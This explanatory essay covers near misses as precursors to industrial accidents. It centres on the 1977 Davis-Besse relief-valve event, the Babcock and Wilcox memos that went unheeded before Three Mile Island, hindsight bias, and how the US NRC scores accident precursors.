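# Near misses before major industrial accidents, and whether investigating them would have prevented the losses

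## What a near miss is and what it takes to learn from one

In 1977 a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The operators misread the signals at first but recovered in time to avert an accident. About a year and a half later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators there also misread the signals, and part of the reactor core melted.

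The Davis-Besse event was a near miss, meaning that it did no serious harm but would have done so under slightly different circumstances. Safety researchers also use the terms "close call" and "near accident". Near misses preceded many large accidents. The US National Academy of Engineering, in *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), named the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Concorde crash and the Paddington rail crash in London among the disasters that followed missed signals or dismissed alerts. A proper investigation of the small event would sometimes have prevented the large one, depending on what the small event could have taught and who was in a position to learn it.

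### Precursors and near misses

The Academy's committee, which drew on a workshop of specialists from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power, deliberately chose the broad term "precursor". It defines a precursor as any condition, event or sequence that leads up to an accident, a "building block" of the accident. Precursors include equipment failures and human errors inside an organisation, as well as earthquakes and hurricanes outside it.

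A near miss is a precursor with nearly all the blocks in place. The nuclear safety consultant William Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, put the relation as rough arithmetic:

accident = precursor + aggravating factors − mitigating factors

In a near miss, only something small or unreliable separates what happened from an accident. A driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody has had a near miss, because there would have been a collision if another car had been there. At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, a steam pipe broke in the mid-1990s and injured no one because the workers happened to be at lunch. Not everyone would count the Millstone case as a near miss, although luck is the weakest form of protection. *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses* (2022) says that English health care defines a near miss as an incident that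 somebody prevented, and that several other definitions are also in use in the field. An escape by pure luck does not obviously fit the English definition.

Poor maintenance makes many accidents more likely without being part of the sequence that leads to any one of them, so the Academy's committee separated such background conditions from events. If a maintenance crew mistakenly leaves a valve shut, for example, that event is a precursor, while the backlog of work that made the mistake likely is a background condition. A written warning, such as an audit or a memo, records someone's judgement of what could happen. A manager can dispute its reasoning, whereas an event proves that at least part of the sequence can occur.

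People looking back from an accident tend to group all of this together. In 2002 Davis-Besse had another serious problem, corrosion of the lid of its reactor vessel, and Corcoran listed 18 precursors to it. The list includes something happening at the plant, a growing build-up of rust-coloured deposits, but also the use of an alloy prone to cracking and the regulator's criticism of the plant's corrosion programme. Corcoran noted that nobody could have known directly about two of the entries, the small cracks and the acid that seeped out of them, so the list is less damning than its length suggests.

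### Where to set the threshold

Some organisations count far fewer events as precursors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the word only for events above a set level of severity. Such a threshold might be the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. It can also be a minimum conditional probability of an accident, meaning the chance that the event would have become an accident given what had already failed.

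Any threshold for what counts as a near miss involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed signals. False alarms are reported events that carried no real risk, while missed signals are risky events that people failed to report or failed to recognise as risky.

Low thresholds produce many false alarms. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for US aviation, accepts reports of almost anything a pilot or controller thinks significant. When the National Academy of Engineering wrote about it, the system was receiving about 2,900 reports a month and had the staff to log 15 to 20 per cent of them. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter from the University of Glasgow, says that many submissions only remind operators of hazards they already understand and find hard to avoid, and that the money spent on reporting might do more good if they spent it on safety improvements.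 Frequent warnings can also lead people to stop heeding them. In *The Opportunity of Precursors*, James Bagian (2004) described the patient safety programme he directed at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals. His staff found enough problems to issue 100 alerts a day, but issued three or four a month because they expected people to ignore a constant stream. He accepted that a patient might one day come to harm from a hazard they had held back.

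High or very exact thresholds for reporting cause people to miss signals. Air traffic controllers once did not report a near miss over La Guardia airport in New York because it did not meet the technical definition of an "operational error"; Michal Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, calls this defining a danger away. The Academy's committee found the same problem in the chemical industry, where staff noticed events their managers would have wanted to hear about but did not report them because they fell outside the programme's definition. An exact definition also requires someone to have already worked out what can go wrong. The committee thought that a precise definition might be impossible for new technologies and for systems without a quantitative risk analysis.

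The number of reports can understate how common a hazard is, as one of Bagian's cases shows. A hospital reported that a patient had been pinned against a magnetic resonance scanner by the "sandbags" meant to steady him, which contained magnetic particles instead of sand. Nobody had reported this before, so statistically the problem was negligible. His staff visited hospitals anyway, inside and outside the department's network, and found that similar incidents were common. Pens and paper clips flew out of shirt pockets and sometimes struck patients. The staff sent an alert to the whole system. The broad definition of a near miss therefore looks safer where nobody has yet identified the hazards, provided that someone has the time and authority to set most of the reports aside.

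### Why investigators value near misses and still argue about them

Near misses are more frequent than accidents, though the ratio is disputed. They are also easier to investigate. After a disaster, the wreckage may be too badly damaged for a reliable reconstruction, some witnesses may be dead, and the survivors and their employers may say little for fear of liability. After a near miss, the equipment is usually intact and people are more willing to talk. Asking for near misses can also change what people report. Bagian writes that close calls made up 0.05 per cent of reports under his department's old system and 95 per cent under the new one, which emphasised them. But the Academy's committee noted that some organisations prefer oral to written notification because, if an accident follows, a file showing that the company knew of the precursor and did nothing can increase its liability.

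Deciding what a near miss means is harder. At Davis-Besse, a valve stuck open and the operators recovered. One engineer could reasonably take the event as evidence that the plant tolerates a stuck valve, and another as evidence that one slow decision would have led to disaster. The National Academy of Engineering called such events inherently ambiguous for this reason. It added that accidents are partly random, so nobody can promise that a given fix will prevent one, and a fix prompted by a near miss is easier to refuse than one prompted by deaths. Each time the same event recurs without harm, the reassuring interpretation becomes more persuasive. Sociologists use the term normalisation of deviance for the end point, when people accept a departure from the design or the rules because it has not yet hurt anyone.

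One question Corcoran recommends for analysing an event is what kept the consequences from being worse. The answer helps settle such arguments. The event is fairly reassuring if the consequences were limited by a barrier that engineers built for the purpose and that would work again tomorrow, but not if they were limited because workers happened to be at lunch.

### The four steps

A near miss can help prevent an accident only if someone notices it, someone analyses it, the findings reach the people at risk, and those people act on them. Tamuz divides the process into seven stages and points out that real organisations return to earlier stages and skip others. The four steps above are enough to locate a failure, and each has, in at least one case, been the only one to fail.

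For an organisation to notice a near miss, someone has to report it, and people often don't because they fear blame, feel loyal to a colleague or lack time. Bagian's programme promised not to use its analyses to punish anyone, excluding only crimes, acts under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and deliberately unsafe acts. Reports rose thirtyfold afterwards, though he says he cannot prove that the promise was the cause.

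The way near misses are filed can hinder analysis. When two aircraft came too close, US air traffic centres recorded an "operational error" if they held the controller accountable and a "pilot deviation" if they held the pilot accountable. Events with different labels went into separate databases, which made it harder to find what they had in common.

The Boeing 757 is a clear example of a lesson that analysts drew but did not get across. Staff at the Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent wake behind 757s while following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, these data did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which sets the rules. The reporting system could recommend changes but not make them, and the officials took no corrective action until wake turbulence had contributed to several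 accidents.

An organization may also fail to act on what it learns. Under the old Veterans Affairs system, fewer than half of the events that received an in-depth analysis led to any action. Bagian puts the share without action under the new system at less than 1 per cent, but concedes that not every action works.

### Four questions for judging a case

Finding the step that failed shows where the lesson was lost. It does not show that the lesson would have stopped the accident. That takes a stricter test, with four questions for any near miss and the accident that came after it:

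1. Was the mechanism the same?
2. Could people have drawn the lesson from what they knew then?
3. Was there time, and a route, for the lesson to reach those at risk?
4. Would the remedy have broken the accident sequence?

If the answer to any of these questions is clearly no, the claim that investigation would have prevented the accident is wrong, and if any answer is doubtful, the claim remains doubtful.

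A near miss is a useful match for a later accident only when both involve the same specific mechanism, either the part that fails or the mistake that people make in response. Corcoran treats the sinking of the US submarine Squalus, in which half the crew survived, as a precursor to the loss of the submarine Thresher with everyone aboard. His reason is that both lost hull integrity, but that is true of almost any submarine that sinks.

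An accident can follow its warning within days and in the same place. On 8 January 2002 a woman died in an operating room at St. Raphael Hospital in Connecticut because staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Three days later a second woman died in the same room in the same way. The first event was itself a fatal accident rather than a near miss, but the same questions apply. The mechanism was identical and no other site needed to be warned, so whether an investigation would have prevented the second death depends on whether anyone could have worked out within three days what had killed the first patient.

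Learning from a near miss requires examining the proposed remedy as closely as the warning. In the 757 case, requiring a longer distance between aircraft would have reduced the hazard directly. A circular urging pilots to be careful would have done little, because the pilots who nearly lost control were skilled and were obeying the existing distance rule.

### Hindsight bias

What people could have known at the time is the hardest of these things to judge, because the judge already knows the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) separates it from ordinary learning by whether a person applies the new knowledge to present decisions or to past ones. A doctor who uses today's X-ray to treat a tumour is learning, but one who uses it to argue that a colleague should have seen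 the tumour in an earlier X-ray, which looks fine to the unaided eye, is showing hindsight bias.

Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiment in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. Those who were not told an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the passages. In every one, the students who were told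 an outcome gave it a higher probability than the students who were told nothing did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

He then told a new group to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another group had to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

The most troubling result for accident inquiries is that knowing the outcome changes which evidence people consider relevant. Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each sentence of the passage on a seven-point scale. One sentence reported that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one of the samples, students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An investigator who reads a company's files after an explosion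 also knows the outcome, so a memo about the valve that failed will stand out from many others that looked just as urgent when they were written.

Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. The open-science group FORRT lists three in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The third attempt, from 2024, also failed, but its summary is worded so similarly to theirs that both may rest on the same data. The size of the effect in short written vignettes is therefore uncertain. But studies with other designs also support the existence of the bias. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers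 on it, with evidence from medical diagnosis, auditing and judgements of legal negligence.

Knowing about hindsight bias does little to protect against it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, while helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might help. Roese and Vohs report that people show less of the bias when they consider other explanations for what happened. Investigators can apply both ideas when they ask what people knew then, by using only material that existed before the accident, such as logs, memos and instrument readings, and asking what else it could have meant to a competent reader. Bagian writes that before any large and risky undertaking, people come to the manager at the last minute with doubts about many parts of it. Investigators therefore have to weigh the doubt that came true against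 the others the manager faced at the time.

The test cannot correct for the way cases become famous. Textbooks include the stuck valve at Davis-Besse because Three Mile Island followed, but they leave out stuck valves that led to no accident anywhere. Famous pairs of near misses and accidents therefore cannot show on their own how often an engineer would have been right to raise the alarm over a similar event.

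## The Davis-Besse event of 1977 and the Three Mile Island accident

Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had nearly identical reactors made by Babcock and Wilcox. At both plants, a relief valve stuck open and the crew then cut back the pumps that were replacing the lost water. Two of the manufacturer's engineers understood the danger after Davis-Besse and described it in memos more than a year before Three Mile Island. These memos are direct evidence of what people knew at the time, whereas most claims that a near miss could have prevented an accident depend on a guess about what people might have worked out.

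### How a reactor can lose water while the gauge reads high

In a pressurised water reactor, a loop of water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where the heat turns a separate supply of water into steam to drive the turbine. Devanney, in *A Little Background*, puts the pressure in the core's loop at 150 atmospheres, high enough to keep the water from boiling. Steam cools the fuel far less effectively than water does.

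A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the loop by a pipe, controls the pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam above. Heaters raise the pressure by making more steam, and a spray of cooler water lowers it by condensing some. If the pressure still climbs too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens to let steam out and closes once the pressure has dropped. If the relief valve sticks open, the operators can shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

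A relief valve stuck open leaks coolant from the reactor until somebody shuts it off. As the pressure falls, the high-pressure injection system automatically starts emergency pumps that force water into the cooling loop. The operators then have to decide when the reactor has enough water to stop the pumps. Neither plant had a gauge that measured the water above the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank above the loop. If the tank had plenty of water, they assumed the loop was full.

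This works for most leaks but not for one at the top of the pressurizer. When steam escapes there, the pressure drops and water moves up from the loop to replace it. The lower pressure also lets hot water elsewhere in the loop boil, and the bubbles push more water into the pressurizer. The level therefore rises while the total amount of water falls, much as the liquid in a shaken bottle of fizzy water climbs to the neck and spills out when someone opens it.

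Operators also had good reason to worry about a high water level in the pressurizer. A pressurizer completely full of water, which they called "solid", has no steam cushion, so a small change in temperature can cause a large swing in pressure and possibly damage the pipes. Operators were trained to avoid this, so a crew that saw the level climbing with the injection pumps running would naturally turn the pumps down.

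### The two events

Davis-Besse was a new plant near Toledo, still in its first months of increasing power. On the evening of 24 September 1977 it was running at 9 per cent power when a false signal in a control system closed a valve and cut the water supply to one of its two steam generators. A backup pump then failed to reach full speed, and the other steam generator ran short of water as well. Less heat was now leaving the water that cooled the core, so the water expanded and its pressure rose. Within 40 seconds the relief valve received nine signals to open and close, and then stuck open.

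The operators shut down the reactor by hand. High-pressure injection started automatically, but they stopped it when the pressurizer level began to recover, although the pressure was still low. Water in the loop was boiling within about six minutes. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor in charge that night, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His crew took about 20 minutes to recognise that the valve was open and shut the block valve. *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977), an entry from the scoring programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up after the Three Mile Island accident, gives about 25 minutes. The reactor was not damaged.

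At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island was running at 97 per cent of full power. Workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the steam generators' water when the pumps supplying that water stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left valves shut in their pipes, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. Within seconds of the first pumps stopping, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stayed open. A light on the control panel suggested that it had shut, because the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open.

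High-pressure injection started after about two minutes. Less than three minutes later, with the pressurizer level rising, the operators shut off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. The water in the loop then began to boil. The crew should have realized from the hot pipe downstream of the relief valve that water was escaping through the valve, but it had been leaking for some time and they were used to high readings there.

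For about the first 100 minutes of the accident, the main circulation pumps kept the core cool by driving a mixture of water and steam through it. The pumps shook badly as the steam increased, and the operators then turned the last of them off. The top of the core was soon uncovered. A supervisor who had just come on duty had the block valve shut at 6.22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. By then the core was overheating, and about half of it eventually melted.

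| | Davis-Besse, 24 September 1977 | Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 9 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Start | Loss of water to the steam generators | Loss of water to the steam generators |
| Relief valve | Stuck open after repeated cycling | Stuck open after opening once |
| Pressurizer level | Rose while pressure was low | Rose while pressure was low |
| High-pressure injection | Crew stopped it | Crew cut it back sharply |
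| Time to shut the block valve | About 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Damage to the core | None | About half melted |

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. The amount depends on the power it was running at and for how long. Three Mile Island was running at almost 11 times the power of Davis-Besse, where the fuel was also nearly fresh, so the Davis-Besse core produced far less heat to boil water away. The crew's alertness explains part of the good outcome at Davis-Besse, and the low power, which was not a deliberate safeguard, explains much of the rest.

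### What the manufacturer did with the warning

The manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, investigated the Davis-Besse event, and the plant's owner told the regulator about it. This contradicts a common account, repeated by the National Academy of Engineering, that no information about the event left the plant. Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to the site, and he briefed about 30 of the company's staff when he came back.

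On 23 October 1977, a month after the first event, the pressure at Davis-Besse dropped again, and this time an operator prevented high-pressure injection from starting at all. Kelly had already discussed the problem with Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling. On 1 November, Kelly sent colleagues a memo on customer guidance for high-pressure injection. He described both events and asked what the company should tell customers about when they could safely turn the pumps off. He suggested that once injection has started, operators should leave it running unless the temperature is steady or falling, the pressurizer level is rising, and the pressure is at least 1,600 pounds per square inch and rising.

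Frank Walters, who worked in the department that served operating plants, replied. He had talked to the training staff and thought the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly given how the company had trained them. The training assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak. He also asked what would happen to the equipment if the pressurizer filled completely with water. Walters had in effect identified the mistake in the training, but he used it, fairly, to defend the operators, and the training did not change.

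Dunn took the matter up in February 1978 with a memo to Jim Taylor, the manager of licensing, whose department dealt with the regulator. Had the reactor been at full power with well-used fuel, Dunn wrote, it was possible and perhaps probable that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. A staff report to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reproduces the memo. Dunn wanted operators to stop high-pressure injection in only two situations:

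1. A separate set of low-pressure pumps has been delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps can, and has done so steadily for about 10 minutes.
2. The pressure has returned to its normal operating value, and the water leaving the core is no hotter than normal.

In either case, the pressurizer level alone would no longer be a reason to turn off the pumps. Dunn called the problem "a very serious matter" and copied the memo to ten people, including Kelly and Bruce Karrasch, whose department was responsible for how the parts of the plant worked together. Later that month, after talking to colleagues who dealt with the plants, Dunn sent Taylor a second memo with a simpler rule, which was that operators should keep the pumps on until the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point.

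Babcock and Wilcox had a form for reporting safety concerns, which triggered a formal review that could end with a report to the NRC. Dunn had written ordinary memos instead, so the licensing department treated them as a question about operating procedures and left it to the department that served the plants. This was somewhat logical, since Dunn was asking for a change in procedure, but it meant that nobody was required to decide by a certain date whether he was right.

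The service department shared the doubts Walters had raised in November. In August 1978 one of its managers, Donald Hallman, put them to Karrasch in a memo. If operators followed Dunn's rule, the pressurizer could fill with water. Hallman asked whether that might raise the pressure enough to cause damage, and whether water rushing through the relief valve might damage the pipes and the tank beyond it. He wrote that these questions were why his department had not told the plants about the new rule, and that the existing policy might leave the core uncovered.

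By August a manager had written down both the reason for delay and the danger of delaying. Hallman's questions were sensible, and a company shouldn't change an emergency procedure in all its plants without checking them. But the possible damage to the core was more serious than the possible damage to piping, and the company could have issued a temporary instruction while Karrasch's department worked on the answer. The question was still unresolved in March 1979, nearly eight months after Hallman asked it. The company sent the plants an instruction on high-pressure injection on 4 April, seven days after the accident.

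By July 1979 newspapers were reporting that Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or made it much less serious, if it had passed on its own analyses in time. The question reached the NRC's staff, and *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* was part of their response.

### What the plant owners did with outside experience

Information about the Davis-Besse event could also have reached Three Mile Island without the manufacturer's help. Toledo Edison, which owned Davis-Besse, filed reports on it with the NRC, and other companies could read such reports. Metropolitan Edison ran Three Mile Island. Its parent company, General Public Utilities, owned several plants and had a service company to provide engineering support.

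A technical analyst reviewed the outside reports, and the post required no nuclear background. An analyst without one could pass a report about a faulty pump to the people who maintained pumps, but was much less likely to see why a crew's reaction to a rising water level at a plant in Ohio mattered in Pennsylvania. When a programme to screen the reports properly was suggested in 1978, the reply was that it would not be cost effective, but the accident cost far more than any such programme would have.

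Even a good analyst might have missed the event's wider lesson because of how people described it. The NRC entry lists the failure sequence in five steps, from the false signal to the closing of the block valve, but none of them is the crew's decision to stop high-pressure injection. The entry was written after the Three Mile Island accident, when every specialist in the field knew how important that decision was. A reader of the list could reasonably conclude that Toledo Edison needed to repair a control system that had misfired and a valve that had stuck. Those repairs would not have fixed the valve at Three Mile Island. The lesson for every similar plant lay in what the operators did and why it had seemed right to them.

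The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that, in a number of important cases, the manufacturer and the two utility companies did not acquire enough information about safety problems, did not adequately analyse what they had, or did not act on it. This description of the general failure is close to the four steps. The Commission's first example was Davis-Besse.

### What the regulator knew

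The NRC learned of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse within days. *Loss of Reactor Coolant Pressure*, an early NRC notice based on unverified information, recorded that Toledo Edison had reported the event to the agency's regional office in Chicago, and gave the cause as a relief valve that had failed to close. The NRC still needed to work out what the crew's response implied for other plants.

The President's Commission found that an NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make a mistake in an event of this type. The NRC did not pass this on to the companies that ran the plants.

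James Creswell, an inspector in the NRC's Chicago office, was also concerned about how the crew and equipment at Davis-Besse had behaved in several events. He pressed his concerns inside the agency for more than a year without getting answers that satisfied him. On 22 March 1979 he went around his superiors and took them to two of the NRC's commissioners. The accident happened six days later. Creswell persisted despite a poor reporting route and reached people with the authority to act, but too late for them to use what he told them.

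### Other warnings

The commission's staff considered Davis-Besse one of five earlier events that foreshadowed the accident. They judged that proper attention to any one of the five might have prevented it. There were many earlier warnings, including some from Three Mile Island itself.

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, reached much the same conclusion as Dunn by studying very small leaks on paper. He found that the pressurizer level was not a reliable guide to the water in the core, so an operator who trusted it might stop the injection too early. The Authority, a public power company that was buying Babcock and Wilcox reactors, sent his analysis to the manufacturer in the spring of 1978, and copies reached the NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety. Babcock and Wilcox did not answer until early 1979.

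A manager could dispute the warning in Michelson's report on its own, but the Davis-Besse event made it much harder to dismiss. His calculation explained why the gauge had misled the crew, and the crew's mistake showed that real operators would do what he feared. Babcock and Wilcox had his report and an account of the event in its offices at the same time.

According to the President's Commission, this type of relief valve had failed 11 times before, and in nine of those failures it had stuck open. One failure was at Three Mile Island's second reactor, on 29 March 1978, when a loss of electrical power opened the valve and the reactor lost pressure. The owner responded by adding the light to the control panel. People had noticed the event, analysed it and acted on it, but the remedy was poor. In 1979 the light gave the crew a reason to think the valve was shut, when a light connected to the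 valve itself would have shown them that it was open.

The same record could have reassured an engineer in 1978, because nine valves had stuck open without a core melting. But at Davis-Besse, at least, the reactor was running at low power, which did much to limit the consequences.

The water purification equipment at Three Mile Island had also developed similar faults at least twice in the 18 months before the accident, and the owner had not corrected them. The commission thought that correcting them might have prevented the events of 28 March. But that would have removed only one of many possible triggers. Any other loss of water to the steam generators could have opened the same valve on another day, and the crew would still have trusted the gauge.

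### Would the warning have prevented the accident?

Both crews faced a stuck relief valve, a rising water level and falling pressure in nearly identical plants, and both turned down the pumps for the same reason. The valves may have stuck for different mechanical reasons, which would matter if the remedy had been a better valve. But Kelly and Dunn wanted to change what operators did after a leak had started, whatever its cause.

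Hindsight bias also does little to weaken the case. Kelly wrote his memo within six weeks of the event and Dunn wrote his within five months, both before the Three Mile Island accident. Dunn predicted that the outcome would be worse at full power. His memo may have stood out less in Taylor's office than it does now, but the company did not simply overlook it, since Hallman understood the warning well enough to describe the possible result himself.

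The company also had enough time to send its customers an instruction before the accident, which came 18 months after Davis-Besse and 13 months after Dunn's first memo. It already supplied them with operating guidance, and after the accident it got an instruction out in a week. It could not have moved quite as fast beforehand, because the damage to the core ended the disagreement about priorities. But even if careful work on Hallman's questions had taken six months, there would still have been time left.

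It is less certain that the instruction would have changed what the crew did, although it covered their situation. When the operators turned down the pumps, the pressure was well below normal and falling, so Kelly's rule and both versions of Dunn's would have required them to leave injection running. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on in the early stages.

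However, the crew would have had to trust the rule over their training at four in the morning, with alarms sounding. Derivan's title makes the point that they did what they had learned to do. The manufacturer's simulator, on which they had practised, could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure. A one-page bulletin might simply have been filed. New training that used the Davis-Besse event as its example, with a simulator that could reproduce it, would have had a much better chance of working. The crew also disregarded other signs that night, such as the hot pipe behind the relief valve, which suggests they could have explained away other readings too.

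A crew that had heard of Davis-Besse would still have had time to use the lesson, because the core stayed cool for more than an hour and a half after the valve stuck. In that time they could have turned the pumps up again or shut the block valve. The supervisor who did have it shut had no special information, but he had the advantage of arriving late and looking at the readings without having spent two hours explaining them.

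### The North Anna event and the risk in the remedy

After the accident the NRC adopted its own rule requiring operators to keep high-pressure injection running. An event at the North Anna plant in Virginia in September 1979 led the agency to question the rule. The injection pumps also start when pressure falls without a leak, for instance when the loop cools too quickly and the water in it shrinks. If the operators have to leave them on, the pumps can fill a reactor that was never short of water, and the excess goes out through the relief valve. A relief valve that passes water may stick open and create the kind of leak the rule was meant to deal with.

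This was close to the worry that Walters and Hallman had expressed at Babcock and Wilcox. North Anna suggests that their objection was partly right, though it looks like obstruction to anyone who knows only about Three Mile Island. But the objection did not justify sending nothing, because Dunn's second version already let operators stop the pumps once the water was safely below boiling point. In a plant with no leak, they would soon reach that condition. A rule simply to keep pumping would have been worse than Dunn's, though probably still better at Three Mile Island than the practice it replaced.

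The staff's judgement about the five events is therefore reasonable as worded, with "might", but some of the warnings were much stronger than others. Curing the purification fault would have prevented this accident, but not a similar one that started another way. A proper valve indicator would have helped any crew with a stuck valve. An instruction based on Davis-Besse, backed by training, would have dealt with the mistake that turned a leak into a melted core, and would probably have prevented the accident. The manufacturer's staff had noticed the near miss and analysed it well. Its engineers wanted to send the lesson out, but it stayed inside the company because managers had not finished deciding whether it was safe to send.

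## How the US nuclear regulator scores precursors

Bert Dunn called the problem at Davis-Besse very serious, but his colleagues at Babcock and Wilcox had no agreed scale for comparing it with other problems. The NRC has worked on such a scale since 1979. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, analysts estimate the conditional probability of reactor core damage for events at US nuclear plants.

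### The first report

The idea of scoring precursors is slightly older than the Three Mile Island accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of commercial nuclear plants by listing the ways they could fail and estimating how likely each was. In September 1978, a review panel recommended that the NRC apply the same analysis to precursors as they occurred. The programme began in June 1979, less than three months after the accident. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, thinks the timing was unfortunate because everyone wanted to know how close other events had come to core damage, so the programme paid little attention to how often each kind of event happened.

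*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) gave the first results, for 1969 to 1979. The analysts screened about 19,400 reports from plant owners, chose 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors. They called 52 of these significant, because each had at least a one in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. About 38 per cent of the 52 involved human error.

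From the scores, they estimated the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 occurrences per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The events that stood out were Three Mile Island, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimate. William Cottrell, director of the centre that did the work, wondered in the preface whether anyone in early 1979 could have said if such an accident would happen once in 4 years or once in 100.

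### From an event to a number

The analysts assign a probability of 1 to whatever failed in the real event. They then list what else would have had to fail before the core was damaged, using a branching diagram called an event tree. At each branch, a safeguard either works or fails. The analysts multiply the probabilities along each path that leads to core damage, then add the results to get the total chance of damage.

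Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and the usual cooling pumps stop. Two safeguards remain: a diesel generator that can run other pumps, and a pump driven by steam. Either is enough to protect the core. If the generator fails one time in 100 and the steam pump one time in 20, the chance of core damage is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000.

This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. Strictly, the second number should be the chance that the steam pump fails given that the generator has already failed. If the same crew serviced both machines and could have made the same mistake on each, that chance might be 0.5, and the result becomes

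0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The danger is ten times greater, although neither machine is less reliable on its own. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island, where shut valves blocked the water from all the backup pumps at once. The National Academy of Engineering points out that records of real events can show when failures have wrongly been assumed to be independent, because the two failures will occur together more often than the model predicts.

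Often there has been no storm, and somebody finds that equipment is broken. The analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Say the generator in the example was broken for three months, and the plant loses its grid connection once in 50 years on average. The chance of losing it in those three months is 0.005. Multiplying that by the steam pump's 0.05 chance of failure gives a 0.00025 chance of core damage. With a working generator, the chance over the same period would have been 0.0000025, so the fault raised it by just under 0.00025.

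The analysts also allow for repairs that operators could make during an emergency. According to *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), the first study assumed a 90 per cent chance of repair for a failure that operators could easily correct from the control room, and a 50 per cent chance for one that somebody had to fix at the equipment itself. If no quick repair was possible, it assumed no repair at all. These percentages were judgements, and they could change a score tenfold.

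The early models were also crude in other ways. They used one set of event trees for each of the two US reactor types and covered only four kinds of initial disturbance. Beginning with events from 1994, analysts have used models of specific plants, at first 75 models for more than 100 reactors.

### Thresholds and recent counts

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an equipment fault is a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. The threshold is one in 10,000 for an important precursor and one in 1,000 for a significant precursor. The invented storm would be an important precursor if the two safeguards were independent, and a significant one if the same crew worked on both and made the same mistake each time.

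The threshold can be higher when an event begins with a disturbance such as an unplanned shutdown. The event must then score at least as high as a standard breakdown at the same plant, in which the plant loses its main water supply to the steam generators and its normal means of removing heat. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 did not count as a precursor because analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas that July did count, although it scored lower, at 4 in a million.

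Owners filed 165 event reports in 2024. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts ten precursors for the year, including one that came from an inspection and had no event report. Six involved emergency diesel generators. One faulty generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania accounts for two of the six because the NRC counts each reactor separately.

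There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The yearly rate showed no statistically significant trend within the decade, although precursors at boiling-water reactors became less frequent. Precursors involving diesel generator failures have become more frequent, and the 16 in the last three years equal the record set in 1990–1992, but the NRC found no statistically significant trend in these either. The next edition, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report*, came out in June 2026.

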